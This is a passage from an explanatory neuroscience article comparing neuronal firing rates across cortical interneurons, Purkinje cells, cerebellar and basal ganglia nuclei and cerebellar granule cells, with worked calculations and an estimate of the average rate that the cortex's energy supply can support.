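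Most such recordings identify interneurons by their narrow spikes, which is not very reliable. Su and El-Shamayleh (2026), in *Optotagging in primate cortex uncovers excitatory and inhibitory neuron specializations*, instead used viruses to make either excitatory or inhibitory neurons sensitive to blue light. They worked in macaque area V4, which processes visual shapes, and identified each cell by its quick response to the light. When they predicted cell type from two features of the spike's shape, they were right only 63% of the time. Mislabelled cells pull the average firing rates of the two types together, so the true gap between pyramidal cells and interneurons could be wider than studies based on spike shape suggest.

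In V4, the inhibitory neurons averaged 3 Hz without light stimulation and the excitatory neurons 2 Hz. Blue light drove the inhibitory neurons to a median peak of 121 Hz and the excitatory neurons to 61 Hz. But only 38% of the inhibitory neurons responded to visual stimuli, and the median peak in those that did was 11 Hz for bars and 17 Hz for more complex shapes, compared with 26 and 31 Hz in excitatory neurons.

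Inhibitory neurons can thus fire faster than excitatory ones and still respond less to a stimulus. This pattern doesn't hold everywhere in the cortex. In the visual cortex of awake mice, Wang and colleagues found that narrow-spiking cells fired faster than broad-spiking ones while the animals watched moving stripes.

### How Kv3 channels allow fast firing

A neuron that fires hundreds of times a second must recover from each spike within a few milliseconds. The sodium channels that start a spike soon inactivate, meaning they stop conducting and can't reopen until the voltage has fallen. Potassium flowing out of the cell lowers the voltage, but it delays the next spike if it flows for too long.

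Kv3 channels let potassium out of the neuron during a spike but not before it. In the best-studied type, Kv3.1b, current begins to flow only when the voltage rises to between −15 and −10 millivolts, and half the channels are open at about +15 millivolts, according to *Modulation of Neuronal Potassium Channels During Auditory Processing*. These voltages are far above the threshold for a spike, so the channels stay shut as the neuron approaches threshold and don't make it harder for the neuron to fire.

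Once the spike is under way, Kv3 channels open quickly and bring the voltage down early. This shortens the spike, so fewer sodium channels inactivate and those that do can recover sooner. The Kv3 channels then close quickly as the voltage falls, which stops the outward current before it can delay the next spike.

The human slices fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues found that cells with shorter spikes had higher maximum rates, and fitted a straight line to the data:

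instantaneous maximum (Hz) = 922 − 1,749 × spike width (ms)

The predicted maximum firing rate is about 502 Hz for a spike width of 0.24 milliseconds and about 397 Hz for a width of 0.30 milliseconds. An extra 0.06 milliseconds of width therefore corresponds to a drop of about 100 Hz.

Factors other than spike width also affect a cell's maximum firing rate. Human and monkey cells had spikes of almost the same width, yet the monkey cells had a maximum rate about a third higher. In mice, cells in visual cortex fired faster than those in entorhinal cortex and had narrower spikes, but their membranes also responded to current almost twice as quickly.

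Genetic and drug experiments provide more direct evidence that Kv3 channels are responsible, which a correlation between width and rate can't show. *Modulation of Neuronal Potassium Channels During Auditory Processing* describes such experiments in several types of neuron, in which Kv3.1b helped end spikes quickly and allowed rates of several hundred hertz. A related channel, Kv2.2, can take over this role in some auditory neurons and support rates above 100 Hz.

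*Case Report* describes a variant of the Kv3.2 gene that causes severe epilepsy. The variant produces a channel that opens at lower voltages than normal and closes more slowly. The mutation makes the channel more active, but the article predicts that it would impair fast spiking, because potassium would flow at the wrong time.

Kv3 channels are also common in fast-firing neurons outside the cortex. *Voltage-gated potassium channels as a potential therapeutic target* lists Purkinje cells, nuclei of the basal ganglia and several groups of auditory neurons in the brainstem. The channels raise the rate a neuron can sustain, but they don't make it fire, since cortical interneurons have them and still aren't spiking most of the time.

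### How often Purkinje cells fire

Purkinje cells produce two kinds of spike. Simple spikes are ordinary action potentials, which the cell fires at tens of hertz. Complex spikes occur about once a second, when a climbing fibre (an axon from the inferior olive, in the brainstem) strongly excites the cell. Each complex spike is a burst of small peaks, called spikelets, followed by a short pause in simple spikes.

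In *Cerebellar modules operate at different frequencies*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2014) measured both kinds in 104 Purkinje cells from awake, resting mice. The cells belonged to two groups that form alternating stripes across the cerebellum. Zebrin-positive cells contain a lot of zebrin, an enzyme that helps break down sugar, while zebrin-negative cells contain little.

| Cells in awake mice | Simple spikes | Complex spikes |
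|---|---|---|
| Zebrin-negative (47 cells) | 96 Hz | 1.13 Hz |
| Zebrin-positive (57 cells) | 61 Hz | 0.92 Hz |

The average over all 104 cells is about 77 Hz, but it depends on the share of each group in the sample. Recording mostly from zebrin-negative parts of the cerebellum would give a higher average for Purkinje cells.

The two groups also occupy different regions, so location could have explained the difference. To test this, Zhou and colleagues recorded cells in neighbouring stripes, in mice whose stripes were visible under a microscope. The zebrin-negative cells still fired about twice as fast (76 Hz versus 36 Hz), although this sample had only 17 cells. The gap also persisted when the team altered the cells' synaptic input, and it shrank when they blocked the TRPC3 ion channel. Much of the difference therefore seems to come from the Purkinje cells themselves.

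Purkinje cells in monkeys fire somewhat more slowly than the mouse averages. In *Releasing Dentate Nucleus Cells from Purkinje Cell Inhibition Generates Output*, Ishikawa, Tomatsu and colleagues (2014) recorded 188 cells related to wrist movements in three monkeys. Simple spikes averaged 38 to 47 Hz, depending on the monkey, before the cue indicating where to move. Complex spikes averaged about 0.6 Hz around the time of the movement.

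These monkey recordings came from one part of the cerebellum and included only cells that responded during the task, so the comparison with mice doesn't establish a species difference. Even among mice, the average depends on the region. Purkinje cells in the flocculus, a small lobe that helps control eye movements, fired at 52 to 55 Hz in *Purkinje cell responses during visually and vestibularly driven smooth eye movements*. In awake rats, *Cerebellar Cortex 4–12 Hz Oscillations and Unit Phase Relation* reports 41 Hz for 126 Purkinje cells. It also reports 7 Hz for Golgi cells, which are inhibitory interneurons, so not all inhibitory cells in the cerebellum fire at high rates.

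Average firing rates for Purkinje cells mostly fall between about 40 and 100 Hz across studies, a narrow range compared with the spread among pyramidal cells. Researchers are also less likely to overlook Purkinje cells, because a neuron firing at 40 Hz produces 4,800 spikes in a two-minute recording.

Complex spikes add little to a Purkinje cell's total firing rate. In four cells from an awake cat, *The dynamic relationship between cerebellar Purkinje cell simple spikes and the spikelet* reports 40 simple spikes and 0.77 complex spikes per second, most often with three spikelets each. Even if every spikelet counted as a separate spike, complex spikes would add about 2.3 Hz, or 6%.

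### How Purkinje cells fire without input

Purkinje cells keep firing when they receive no synaptic input. Most neurons settle at a resting voltage below the threshold for a spike, but a Purkinje cell's own currents push its voltage back up to threshold after each spike. Researchers agree that sodium channels drive this cycle, but they disagree about which part of the sodium current sets the rate.

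The traditional explanation relies on the resurgent sodium current, which Indira Raman and Bruce Bean discovered in Purkinje cells in the late 1990s. Researchers have since found it in about 20 types of neuron, according to *Resurgent Sodium Current in Neurons of the Cerebral Cortex* (Quattrocolo, Dunville and Nigro, 2021). *FGF14 modulates resurgent sodium current in mouse cerebellar Purkinje neurons* (Yan, Pablo and colleagues, 2014) describes a mechanism in which a blocking particle plugs some of the open sodium channels during a spike, before they can inactivate in the usual way. As the voltage falls, the particle comes loose and sodium briefly flows in again.

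This current could speed up firing in two ways. The returning sodium pushes the voltage toward the next spike, and the blocked channels avoid normal inactivation, so they can open again sooner.

Weakening the resurgent current slows Purkinje cells. In *The sorting receptor Rer1 controls Purkinje cell function*, cells in slices from normal mice averaged 44 Hz, while cells from mutant mice with a smaller resurgent current averaged 8.5 Hz. Part of the drop came from silent cells, which made up 65% of the mutant cells and 9% of the normal ones. Among the cells that still fired, the average rate was 49 Hz in normal mice and 24 Hz in mutants.

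But the mutation probably left fewer sodium channels of any kind on the cell surface, so it can't isolate the effect of the resurgent current. Yan and colleagues' experiment has a similar problem. Reducing the protein FGF14 weakened the resurgent current and repetitive firing, but also weakened the sodium current that remains after most channels have inactivated.

Brown, Lawson and colleagues (2024), in *A Reinterpretation of the Relationship Between Persistent and Resurgent Sodium Currents*, tried to separate the two currents with dynamic clamp. In this technique, a computer reads a living neuron's voltage, calculates the current that simulated channels would pass at that voltage, and injects it through the recording pipette. This let the researchers add sodium currents with different properties to the same Purkinje cell.

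Adding a standard sodium current made the cells fire faster. A version with about twice as much resurgent current had no further effect. A version with less resurgent current made the cells fire more slowly than the standard one did, as the traditional explanation predicts. But that version also had a much smaller persistent current, the part that keeps flowing because some channels stay open. After testing further versions, Brown and colleagues concluded that the persistent current, not the resurgent current, controls the firing rate.

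The resurgent current fades too soon to bring the cell to its next spike. Below the spiking threshold, it decays with a time constant of about 2 to 3 milliseconds, while a cell firing at 60 Hz has almost 17 milliseconds between spikes. With a time constant of 2.5 milliseconds, only about 2% of the current (exp(−10 ÷ 2.5)) would remain after 10 milliseconds. The persistent current continues throughout the interval and can raise the voltage to threshold.

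This is good evidence that extra resurgent current doesn't make a Purkinje cell fire faster. It's weaker evidence that the cell doesn't need resurgent current at all, because the neurons in the experiment still had their own. Unblocking might still help sodium channels recover between spikes, even if it doesn't determine the firing rate.

### Why a steady rate is useful

A neuron that fires steadily can signal by speeding up or slowing down. A Purkinje cell firing at 45 Hz averages 4.5 spikes every 100 milliseconds. If its spikes came at random, the chance of none in that time would be exp(−4.5), or about 1%. Real Purkinje cells fire more regularly than that, so a 100-millisecond pause is a clear signal. For a pyramidal cell that fires at 0.5 Hz, the chance is 95%, so the same pause carries almost no information.

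Purkinje cells inhibit neurons in the cerebellar nuclei, which carry signals out of the cerebellum, so such a pause can let those neurons fire faster. Ishikawa and colleagues found that 39% to 54% of the Purkinje cells in each monkey slowed down before a wrist movement, and only 15% to 24% sped up. The rest slowed down or sped up, depending on the movement's direction. At about the same time, most neurons in the dentate nucleus, the cerebellar nucleus the team recorded, began to fire faster.

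Most of the dentate neurons sped up without slowing down first. This timing fits a simple release from Purkinje cell inhibition much better than the competing explanation, in which Purkinje cells first inhibit the dentate neurons more strongly and the neurons then rebound with a burst of spikes. However, the recordings alone can't prove that the Purkinje cells caused the increase in firing.

Purkinje cells also fire faster or slower during other behaviours. In *Functional Convergence of Autonomic and Sensorimotor Processing in the Lateral Cerebellum*, 35 of 43 Purkinje cells changed their firing rate over the breathing cycle. Most had both a rise and a fall, and the rise was the larger change in about half of the cells.

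In *Cerebellar Purkinje cells control eye movements with a rapid rate code*, Payne, French and colleagues (2019) found that one extra Purkinje cell spike within 50 milliseconds went with a change in eye speed of about 0.1 degrees per second in monkeys and mice. They then stimulated Purkinje cells in mice with regular or irregular trains of light pulses. The eye movements followed the spike rate to within 3 to 5 milliseconds, and the irregularity of the spikes had no additional effect.

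### The cerebellar nuclei

Neurons in the cerebellar nuclei fire at tens of hertz despite constant inhibition. *Activity of Cerebellar Nuclei Neurons Correlates with ZebrinII Identity* (Beekhof, Gornati and colleagues, 2021) reports averages in awake adult mice of 54 Hz in regions that receive input from zebrin-positive Purkinje cells and 69 Hz in regions with zebrin-negative input. The dentate neurons that Ishikawa and colleagues recorded in monkeys averaged 32 Hz before a movement.

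In mice, about 40 Purkinje cells converge on each of these neurons in the cerebellar nuclei. At the rates Zhou and colleagues measured, those cells would together deliver roughly 2,500 to 3,800 inhibitory spikes per second. The nuclear neurons keep firing partly because, like Purkinje cells, they generate spikes without synaptic input.

The difference between the two regions is surprising, because the faster Purkinje cells should inhibit their targets more. When Beekhof and colleagues blocked synaptic input in slices, they found no significant difference in the nuclear neurons' own activity, so the difference in living mice probably comes from the input. The nuclei also receive excitation from branches of the axons that supply the cerebellar cortex. Stronger excitation in the zebrin-negative regions could outweigh the extra inhibition, but the recordings don't show whether it does.

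Cerebellar nuclei also provide direct evidence that a neuron's ordinary firing rate and its maximum rate can change separately. *Transmitter and ion channel profiles of neurons* describes an experiment in mice in which researchers blocked Kv1 channels, potassium channels that open at lower voltages than Kv3. The neurons fired faster spontaneously but became less able to fire very fast. Kv1 channels limit spontaneous firing and also seem to help sodium channels recover during rapid firing.

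### The basal ganglia

The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, help select and control movements. Their output neurons fire continuously and inhibit the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. *The Origin of Abnormal Beta Oscillations in the Parkinsonian Corticobasal Ganglia Circuits* reports that neurons in the internal globus pallidus, one of the two output nuclei, fire at 57 Hz in healthy monkeys but only 28 Hz in healthy rats. Rodent rates may therefore be too low to use in estimates for the human brain.

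Human recordings come from patients having electrodes implanted. *Asymmetric pallidal neuronal activity in patients with cervical dystonia* found an average of 72 Hz in awake people with a disorder that twists the neck, and described this as similar to the rates in healthy monkeys. In the external globus pallidus, which mainly sends signals to other parts of the basal ganglia, the rate was 0.73 times as high, or about 53 Hz.

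*Properties of oscillatory neuronal activity in the basal ganglia and thalamus* reports a firing rate of 81 Hz in the internal globus pallidus of patients with Parkinson's disease. The rate in a healthy brain is probably lower, because the sample included only neurons with rhythmic activity, and because in monkeys a drug that causes Parkinson-like symptoms raised the average from 57 to 78 Hz.

The choice of subjects matters even more in the subthalamic nucleus, which excites the output nuclei. Its neurons average 6 to 13 Hz in rats, according to studies cited in *Signal enhancement in the output stage of the basal ganglia*, while the rhythmic ones in Parkinson's patients averaged 44 Hz. Species, disease and the selection of cells could each explain part of the difference.

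*Signal enhancement in the output stage of the basal ganglia* cites average rates from 17 to 52 Hz for the external globus pallidus in rodents. Some of this spread may arise because individual cells change their rates over time. Galvan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Variability in the Spiking Activity of Neurons*, recorded individual neurons in awake macaques for 5 to 60 minutes and found that their rates varied substantially. A recording of a minute or two can therefore give a misleading rate for a cell, even if it contains thousands of spikes.

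The neurons that feed signals into this system fire much less often. Projection neurons are by far the most common cells in the striatum, the main input structure of the basal ganglia. *Signal enhancement in the output stage of the basal ganglia*, a modelling study based on rodent recordings, sets their background rate at 0.01 to 2 Hz, with occasional bursts of 17 to 48 Hz that usually last 0.1 to 1 second. A half-second burst at 30 Hz contains 15 spikes, so a cell that produced one such burst a minute and no other spikes would average only 0.25 Hz.

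### The brainstem

Some auditory neurons in the brainstem can fire at several hundred hertz, including cells in the medial nucleus of the trapezoid body, which helps to locate sounds. They depend on Kv3 channels, much as fast-spiking interneurons do. The cells can reach these rates when sound drives them hard, but their average over a day would be lower, as in the cortex.

Vestibular neurons, which signal head movements, typically fire at tens of hertz even when the head is still. Turning the head one way raises this rate and turning it the other way lowers it, so the steady rate serves as a baseline, as it does in Purkinje cells.

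Some neurons fire steadily but slowly. Those that release dopamine, serotonin or noradrenaline across large parts of the brain typically fire at only a few hertz, although many can also fire without input.

### Ordinary and maximum rates compared

A dash means that the studies described above did not measure that rate.

| Cell type | Ordinary rate | Maximum rate | Species and state |
|---|---|---|---|
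| Cortical interneurons, all types | About 2 Hz; 6.4–8.1 Hz in a second study | – | Human patients, asleep; asleep and awake in the second study |
| Fast-spiking interneurons | – | 338 Hz over half a second; 453 Hz instantaneous | Human, slices |
| Inhibitory neurons in area V4 | 3 Hz | 121 Hz (median peak under blue light) | Macaque, no stimulation for the ordinary rate |
| Purkinje cells, simple spikes | 61 Hz (zebrin-positive); 96 Hz (zebrin-negative) | – | Mouse, awake at rest |
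| Purkinje cells, simple spikes | 38–47 Hz | – | Monkey, awake, before a movement |
| Purkinje cells, complex spikes | 0.6–1.1 Hz | – | Monkey and mouse, awake |
| Golgi cells | 7 Hz | – | Rat, awake |
| Cerebellar nuclei | 54–69 Hz | – | Mouse, awake |
| Dentate nucleus | 32 Hz | – | Monkey, awake, before a movement |
| Internal globus pallidus | 57 Hz | – | Monkey, healthy |
| Internal globus pallidus | 72 Hz | – | Human, awake, with cervical dystonia |
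| External globus pallidus | 17–52 Hz | – | Rodents |
| Subthalamic nucleus | 6–13 Hz | – | Rat |
| Subthalamic nucleus, rhythmic cells | 44 Hz | – | Human, with Parkinson's disease |
| Striatal projection neurons | 0.01–2 Hz | 17–48 Hz during bursts | Model values based on rodents, awake and anaesthetised |
| Auditory brainstem neurons with Kv3 channels | – | Several hundred hertz | Various experiments and simulations |

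## How often do cerebellar granule cells fire?

Cerebellar granule cells probably average about 1 Hz over a day, though anything from 0.1 to 3 Hz fits the available recordings. In awake mice, they fired about once every eight seconds at rest and about five times a second during running. No recordings from people have established the rate in humans.

Granule cells make up about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, so a 1 Hz change in their average rate changes the brain's average rate per neuron by about 0.8 Hz. Across the range from 0.1 to 3 Hz, the brain's average therefore changes by more than 2 Hz. By comparison, raising every Purkinje cell from 50 to 100 Hz would add less than 0.02 Hz.

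### Why electrodes miss granule cells

Granule cells are among the smallest and most tightly packed neurons in the brain. Each has about four short dendrites, and each dendrite receives input from one mossy fibre, an axon that brings signals into the cerebellum. The currents entering and leaving such a compact cell largely cancel a short distance away, so an electrode must be very close to detect a spike. It is then also close to many other granule cells, whose spikes look much the same.

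In *A deep learning strategy to identify cell types across species* (2025), Beau, Herzfeld and colleagues tested how well Neuropixels probes could pick out each type of neuron in the cerebellum of awake mice. They made one cell type at a time sensitive to light, then blocked the synapses with drugs, so that any neuron still responding to the light had to be of that type. In 82 recordings aimed at granule cells, only three cells passed the team's quality checks. Several other candidates responded to the light, but the team couldn't separate their spikes cleanly from those of other cells. Three cells were too few to train the team's software for recognising cell types, so it can't identify granule cells in other recordings.

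Probes with more closely spaced recording sites may be better at detecting granule cells. *Ultra high density Neuropixels probes improve detection and identification in neuronal recordings* (2025) reports that 18 of 37 units in the cerebellum of an electric fish had signals that faded within 20 micrometres, and older probes can easily miss such units. Some of these could be granule cells, but a short-range signal alone doesn't identify one. When the researchers silenced cell bodies in mouse visual cortex with a drug, the only units that kept firing had signals with a similarly short range, and these units were probably axons.

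Another approach is to identify a cell's type from its firing pattern. *Probabilistic Identification of Cerebellar Cortical Neurones across Species* used the rate and irregularity of spontaneous spikes to identify several types with high accuracy. This method can't identify a granule cell that doesn't fire spontaneously.

### What patch recordings found

Patch recording avoids these problems because it measures one cell at a time, whether or not that cell fires. In 2004, Chadderton and colleagues published the first patch recordings from granule cells in living animals. In 46 cells from young, anaesthetised rats, the average spontaneous rate was 0.5 Hz. A puff of air on the whiskers often triggered a burst of about three spikes at roughly 77 Hz. Blocking inhibition raised the spontaneous rate about tenfold.

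Other researchers, including Marblestone and colleagues, have since used 0.5 Hz as a typical firing rate for granule cells. However, this figure comes from anaesthetised animals, so it may not hold for awake ones.

The best measurements from awake animals come from Powell, Mathy and colleagues (2015), in *Synaptic representation of locomotion in single cerebellar granule cells*. They made patch-clamp recordings in lobule V, a region of the cerebellum involved in moving the trunk and limbs, while head-fixed mice stood on a treadmill. The 27 cells recorded while the mice were still fired at an average of 0.12 Hz. About 62% of the cells produced no spikes, so the rest must have averaged about 0.3 Hz.

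The cells rarely fired, even though each received about 60 excitatory signals a second, or 500 for every spike it sent out. In the anaesthetised rats, the cells received only about four a second but fired faster, at 0.5 Hz rather than 0.12 Hz, so reduced input under anaesthesia can't explain the difference. The species, the region and the age of the animals also differed, and with samples this small the gap could be due to chance.

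Powell and colleagues kept recording from seven cells while the mice ran. The cells' average firing rate rose from 0.09 to 5.3 Hz, almost sixtyfold, although the input to granule cells only about doubled. This seems to be partly because neurotransmitter builds up and spills out of busy synapses, which adds a slow current to the brief ones from individual inputs. In a computer model of a granule cell, the brief currents alone produced a firing rate of 1.0 Hz, the slow current alone 2.7 Hz, and both together 9.3 Hz.

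Four of the seven cells fired in bursts, which averaged 12 spikes about 11 milliseconds apart, or nearly 100 Hz within a burst. The bursts came about two seconds apart, so they added only about 6 Hz to a cell's average firing rate.

Even faster bursts can have little effect on the average firing rate. *High Frequency Burst Firing of Granule Cells Ensures Transmission* describes a granule cell, recorded in an awake rabbit, that was silent at rest and fired bursts of about 12 spikes at 530 Hz when the researchers rotated the animal. One such burst a minute would give an average of only 0.2 Hz.

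Rates also differ between regions and between groups of granule cells. *Model cerebellar granule cells can faithfully transmit modulated firing rate signals* collects several higher figures from earlier experiments:

| Animal and state | Granule cells | Average rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat, anaesthetised | 46 cells | 0.5 Hz | Chadderton and colleagues |
| Mouse, anaesthetised | 23 cells | No spikes at first | *In Vivo Differences in Inputs and Spiking Between Neurons* |
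| Mouse, awake and still | 27 cells | 0.12 Hz | Powell and colleagues |
| Mouse, running | 7 cells | 5.3 Hz | Powell and colleagues |
| Rat, anaesthetised | Cells sensitive to limb stimulation | 3.9 Hz in the half with background activity | *Model cerebellar granule cells can faithfully transmit modulated firing rate signals* |
| Mouse, anaesthetised, during vestibular stimulation | Cells in the uvula and nodulus, which process balance | 3.3 Hz | *Model cerebellar granule cells can faithfully transmit modulated firing rate signals* |
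| Cat, not anaesthetised, cerebrum disconnected | Cells sensitive to joint movement | 6 Hz | *Model cerebellar granule cells can faithfully transmit modulated firing rate signals* |

These higher rates can't represent all granule cells. In the cats, cells sensitive to skin touch had no background activity, while those sensitive to joint movement fired at 6 Hz. In rats, the 3.9 Hz average covers only half of the limb-sensitive cells. If the other half were silent, the average for the whole group would be about 2 Hz.

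Patching can also make a granule cell fire when it otherwise wouldn't. In *In Vivo Differences in Inputs and Spiking Between Neurons*, all 23 cells were silent at first and began to fire only when the recording deteriorated. The researchers also saw no spontaneous spikes before they broke through the membrane. If other teams included some damaged cells, their averages will be too high. An error of a few tenths of a hertz would greatly distort the resting rate but barely affect the rate during running.

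### Why theory predicts sparse activity

Around 1970, David Marr and James Albus each proposed that granule cells fire rarely. In their theory, mossy fibres send signals to a far larger number of granule cells, each of which responds only to a particular combination of inputs. Two similar situations then activate groups of granule cells that overlap very little. This lets a Purkinje cell, which receives signals from a huge number of granule cells, learn to respond to one situation without changing its response to the other.

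A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that a granule cell has four mossy fibres, that each is active with probability p independently of the others, and that the cell fires when at least three are active:

probability of firing = 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴

If 20% of mossy fibres are active, about 2.7% of granule cells fire. If the cells needed only two active inputs, 18% would fire. The high threshold therefore keeps activity sparse. In the theory, inhibition from Golgi cells helps to set this threshold.

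The same circuit can also produce dense activity. If half the mossy fibres are active, 31% of granule cells fire, even if each needs at least three active inputs to do so. Whether activity is sparse therefore depends on how much input the cerebellum receives as well as on how its cells are connected.

In *Local synaptic inhibition mediates cerebellar granule cell pattern separation*, Fleming, Field and colleagues (2024) found that few granule cells responded to simple stimuli. They used calcium imaging in awake mice and discarded trials in which the animals moved their bodies. About 5.2% of the imaged cells responded to any one sound, and 1.1% to a gentle puff of air on the face.

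They then blocked inhibition with a drug that acted only on granule cells. The share that responded rose to 13.1% for sounds and 7.7% for air puffs, so many of the quiet cells must have been receiving input already. The groups of cells that responded to different sounds also overlapped more, with the shared fraction rising from 53% to 90%. The mice also performed worse on a movement task they had already learned. This is good evidence that inhibition keeps responses sparse and separate, as the theory requires, at least for simple stimuli.

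### Why imaging also finds dense activity

Other imaging experiments found activity in far more cells. In *Cerebellar granule cells encode the expectation of reward*, Wagner, Kim and colleagues (2017) trained mice to push a handle for sugar water. Of 561 granule cells, 85% changed their activity significantly during the task. Some responded to the movement and others to the reward, the wait before it, or its absence. In *Widespread State-Dependent Shifts in Cerebellar Activity in Locomoting Mice*, Ozden, Dombeck and colleagues (2012) reported that granule cell activity increased widely when mice ran. A later review, *Recent advances in understanding the mechanisms of cerebellar granule cell development*, concludes from work in mice and zebrafish that granule cells may not show the sparse activity the classical theory predicted, but notes that some evidence still supports sparse coding.

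Much of the conflict probably comes from differences in what the animals were doing. A tone activates few mossy fibres in a mouse that isn't moving, while pushing a handle for a reward involves touch, movement and expectation at once. Fleming and colleagues point to this difference, and it fits the patch recordings, in which the same cells were almost silent at rest and fired several times a second during running.

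The studies also measured different things. Fleming and colleagues divided the number of responding cells by an estimate of all the granule cells in view, while Wagner and colleagues divided by the number of cells they had recorded, about 43 per session. Those were likely a small share of the cells present in such a densely packed layer, and cells with no visible signal may be missing. The 85% also includes cells whose activity fell during the movement, and the others became more active at different times, so far fewer than 85% were highly active at any one moment.

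Recording mossy fibres and granule cells together would test more directly whether activity is sparser in the granule cells. *Cerebellar Expansion Recoding During a Mouse Forelimb Reaching Task*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes such recordings in mice reaching for water, but the researchers were still comparing the two.

### What imaging can show about firing rates

According to *A cerebellar granule cell–climbing fiber computation*, imaging is the only practical way to follow large groups of granule cells in mammals, because the cells are so small and close together. But imaging measures changes in brightness, not spikes. Wagner and colleagues expressed each cell's signal relative to its own average and variability, so a rise from 0.1 to 1 Hz could look much like a rise from 1 to 10 Hz. Steady firing is also easy to miss because it tends to become part of the baseline.

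An imaging study can therefore show dense activity even when the average firing rate is low. Suppose 85% of granule cells each fire one burst during a task, and the animal repeats the task every ten seconds. With 3.3 spikes per burst, as in the anaesthetised rats, the average over all the cells would be 0.85 × 3.3 ÷ 10, or about 0.3 Hz. With 12 spikes per burst, as in running mice, it would be about 1 Hz.

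Sparse responses are just as hard to convert to an average firing rate. If 5.2% of cells fired three spikes each in response to a sound, the sound would add only about 0.16 spikes per granule cell. That figure leaves out any firing in the other 95% of cells, and spontaneous spikes could easily contribute more to the average than the response does.

### Estimating the average over a day

Only the patch recordings in awake mice give rates in hertz for both rest and movement, so they are the best starting point. If granule cells spend a fraction f of the day as active as they were in running mice, and the rest as quiet as in mice sitting still, then:

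average rate = (1 − f) × 0.12 Hz + f × 5.3 Hz

| Estimate | Average rate | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 Hz | Cells stay near their resting rate almost all day |
| Middle | 1 Hz | Cells are as active as during running for about four hours a day |
| High | 3 Hz | Cells are that active for slightly more than half the day |

The middle value assumes that granule cells are active for four hours a day, which is a plausible but rough guess. People move for longer than that, but most of their movements are less vigorous than running, and a given movement may not engage the whole cerebellum. The high value allows for groups of cells with steady background activity, such as the limb-sensitive cells in rats, which may have averaged about 2 Hz even under anaesthesia.

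The firing rate during running, 5.3 Hz, is the least reliable number in the calculation. It comes from seven cells in one lobule, recorded for 17 to 65 seconds each, with a standard error of about 1.9 Hz. Running probably drives lobule V more strongly than it drives regions linked to thought or language, so this rate may be too high for much of the cerebellum. An average above 3 Hz is possible, but only if cells fire faster during activity than Powell and colleagues found or stay highly active for most of the day and night.

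All of these estimates assume that human granule cells fire about as often as those of mice. That may be wrong, since output neurons in the basal ganglia fire twice as fast in monkeys as in rats.

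## What average rate can the cortex afford?

In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) estimates that the human cortex's energy supply can support an average firing rate of about 0.16 Hz, or one spike per neuron every six seconds. The estimate rises to 0.94 Hz if all the uncertain assumptions are chosen to give a higher rate. For rat cortex, a similar calculation gives 3 to 5.5 Hz.

These limits come from energy budgets, which compare the energy available with the energy each spike uses. An energy budget covers every neuron, including those that rarely fire, so it avoids electrodes' bias toward active cells. But researchers must estimate most of the energy-use figures indirectly.

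### Why a spike costs energy

A spike is powered by energy the neuron has already stored as differences in ion concentration across its membrane. The neuron must then use metabolic energy to move the ions back.

The sodium-potassium pump, a protein in the membrane, does most of this work. For each molecule of ATP, which supplies energy in cells, it moves three sodium ions out and two potassium ions in, according to *Metabolic Maturation of Auditory Neurones in the Superior Olivary Complex*. This ratio lets researchers convert electric charge into energy. Lennie estimates that one spike moves 3.8 × 10^−10 coulombs of charge across the membrane of a human neuron's axon within the cortex. Each sodium ion carries 1.6 × 10^−19 coulombs, so the cost is:

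3.8 × 10^−10 ÷ 1.6 × 10^−19 ≈ 2.4 × 10^9 sodium ions

2.4 × 10^9 ÷ 3 ≈ 7.9 × 10^8 ATP

The spike also leads to energy use at the synapses. Glutamate, the cortex's main excitatory neurotransmitter, opens channels in the receiving neurons and lets in more sodium, which the pump must remove. The sending neuron has to clear the calcium that triggered the glutamate release and rebuild its vesicles, the small packets that hold the neurotransmitter. Neighbouring support cells (glia) take up the used glutamate and convert it for reuse, which also takes ATP.

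Some costs continue even when a neuron is silent. Sodium constantly leaks into neurons and glia, so the pump must keep working to maintain their resting voltage. Cells also need energy for upkeep, such as replacing proteins and transporting materials along axons. For an average neuron and its share of the glia:

energy use per second = upkeep + resting potentials + (firing rate × cost per spike)

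Solving for the firing rate gives the sustainable rate, the average that a given energy supply can support:

sustainable rate = (energy supply − upkeep − resting potentials) ÷ cost per spike

### The rodent budget

Most later estimates follow the method of Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*. They used measurements of rodent neurons to add up the energy that signalling requires. BioNumbers' *ATP usage on signaling in rodents* gives their cost per spike as 3.84 × 10^8 ATP for the action potential itself and 3.28 × 10^8 for its effects at synapses. Resting potentials account for the remaining 4.4 × 10^8 ATP per neuron per second:

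4 × (3.84 × 10^8 + 3.28 × 10^8) + 4.4 × 10^8 ≈ 3.29 × 10^9 ATP per neuron per second

The 4 at the start is an assumed average firing rate of 4 Hz. Attwell and Laughlin chose it from the upper end of the available averages. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* cites recordings with averages between 1.5 and 4 Hz. The well-known percentages from this budget therefore apply only at 4 Hz. With the same costs and an average of 1 Hz, resting potentials would use the largest share:

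| Use of signalling energy | Share at 4 Hz | Share at 1 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| Action potentials | 47% | 33% |
| Postsynaptic effects (currents in the receiving neurons) | 34% | 24% |
| Resting potentials | 13% | 38% |
| Glutamate recycling | 3% | 2% |
| Calcium entry at the axon terminal | about 3% | 2% |

The budget assumes that rat neurons average 4 Hz, so it can't confirm that rate, but its total can be compared with measurements. At 4 Hz, signalling would use 30 micromoles of ATP per gram of cortex per minute, according to BioNumbers' *Specific energy usage in neocortex*. BioNumbers' *Brain energy usage* gives a measured total of 33 to 50 micromoles, which leaves some energy for upkeep. Each extra hertz would add about 6.5 micromoles, so an average of 10 Hz would require about 69, well above the measured range.

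Laughlin and Sejnowski (2003), in *Communication in Neuronal Networks*, worked backward from the energy supply to the firing rate. Measured energy use in rat cortex, which varies between areas, limits the average rate to between 3 and 5.5 Hz. These figures imply that upkeep takes about 10 micromoles per gram per minute, roughly a quarter of the total.

*Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) later lowered the rodent estimate for action potentials from 47% to 21% of the energy budget. The original estimate had relied on squid axons, which use far more energy per spike than mammalian neurons do.

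### What a spike costs in human cortex

Lennie adapted the rodent energy estimates to human neurons, which are larger. Human and rodent cortex have about the same number of synapses per cubic millimetre, but human cortex has fewer neurons in that space. Each human neuron therefore has more synapses, and axons and dendrites about 2.5 times as long.

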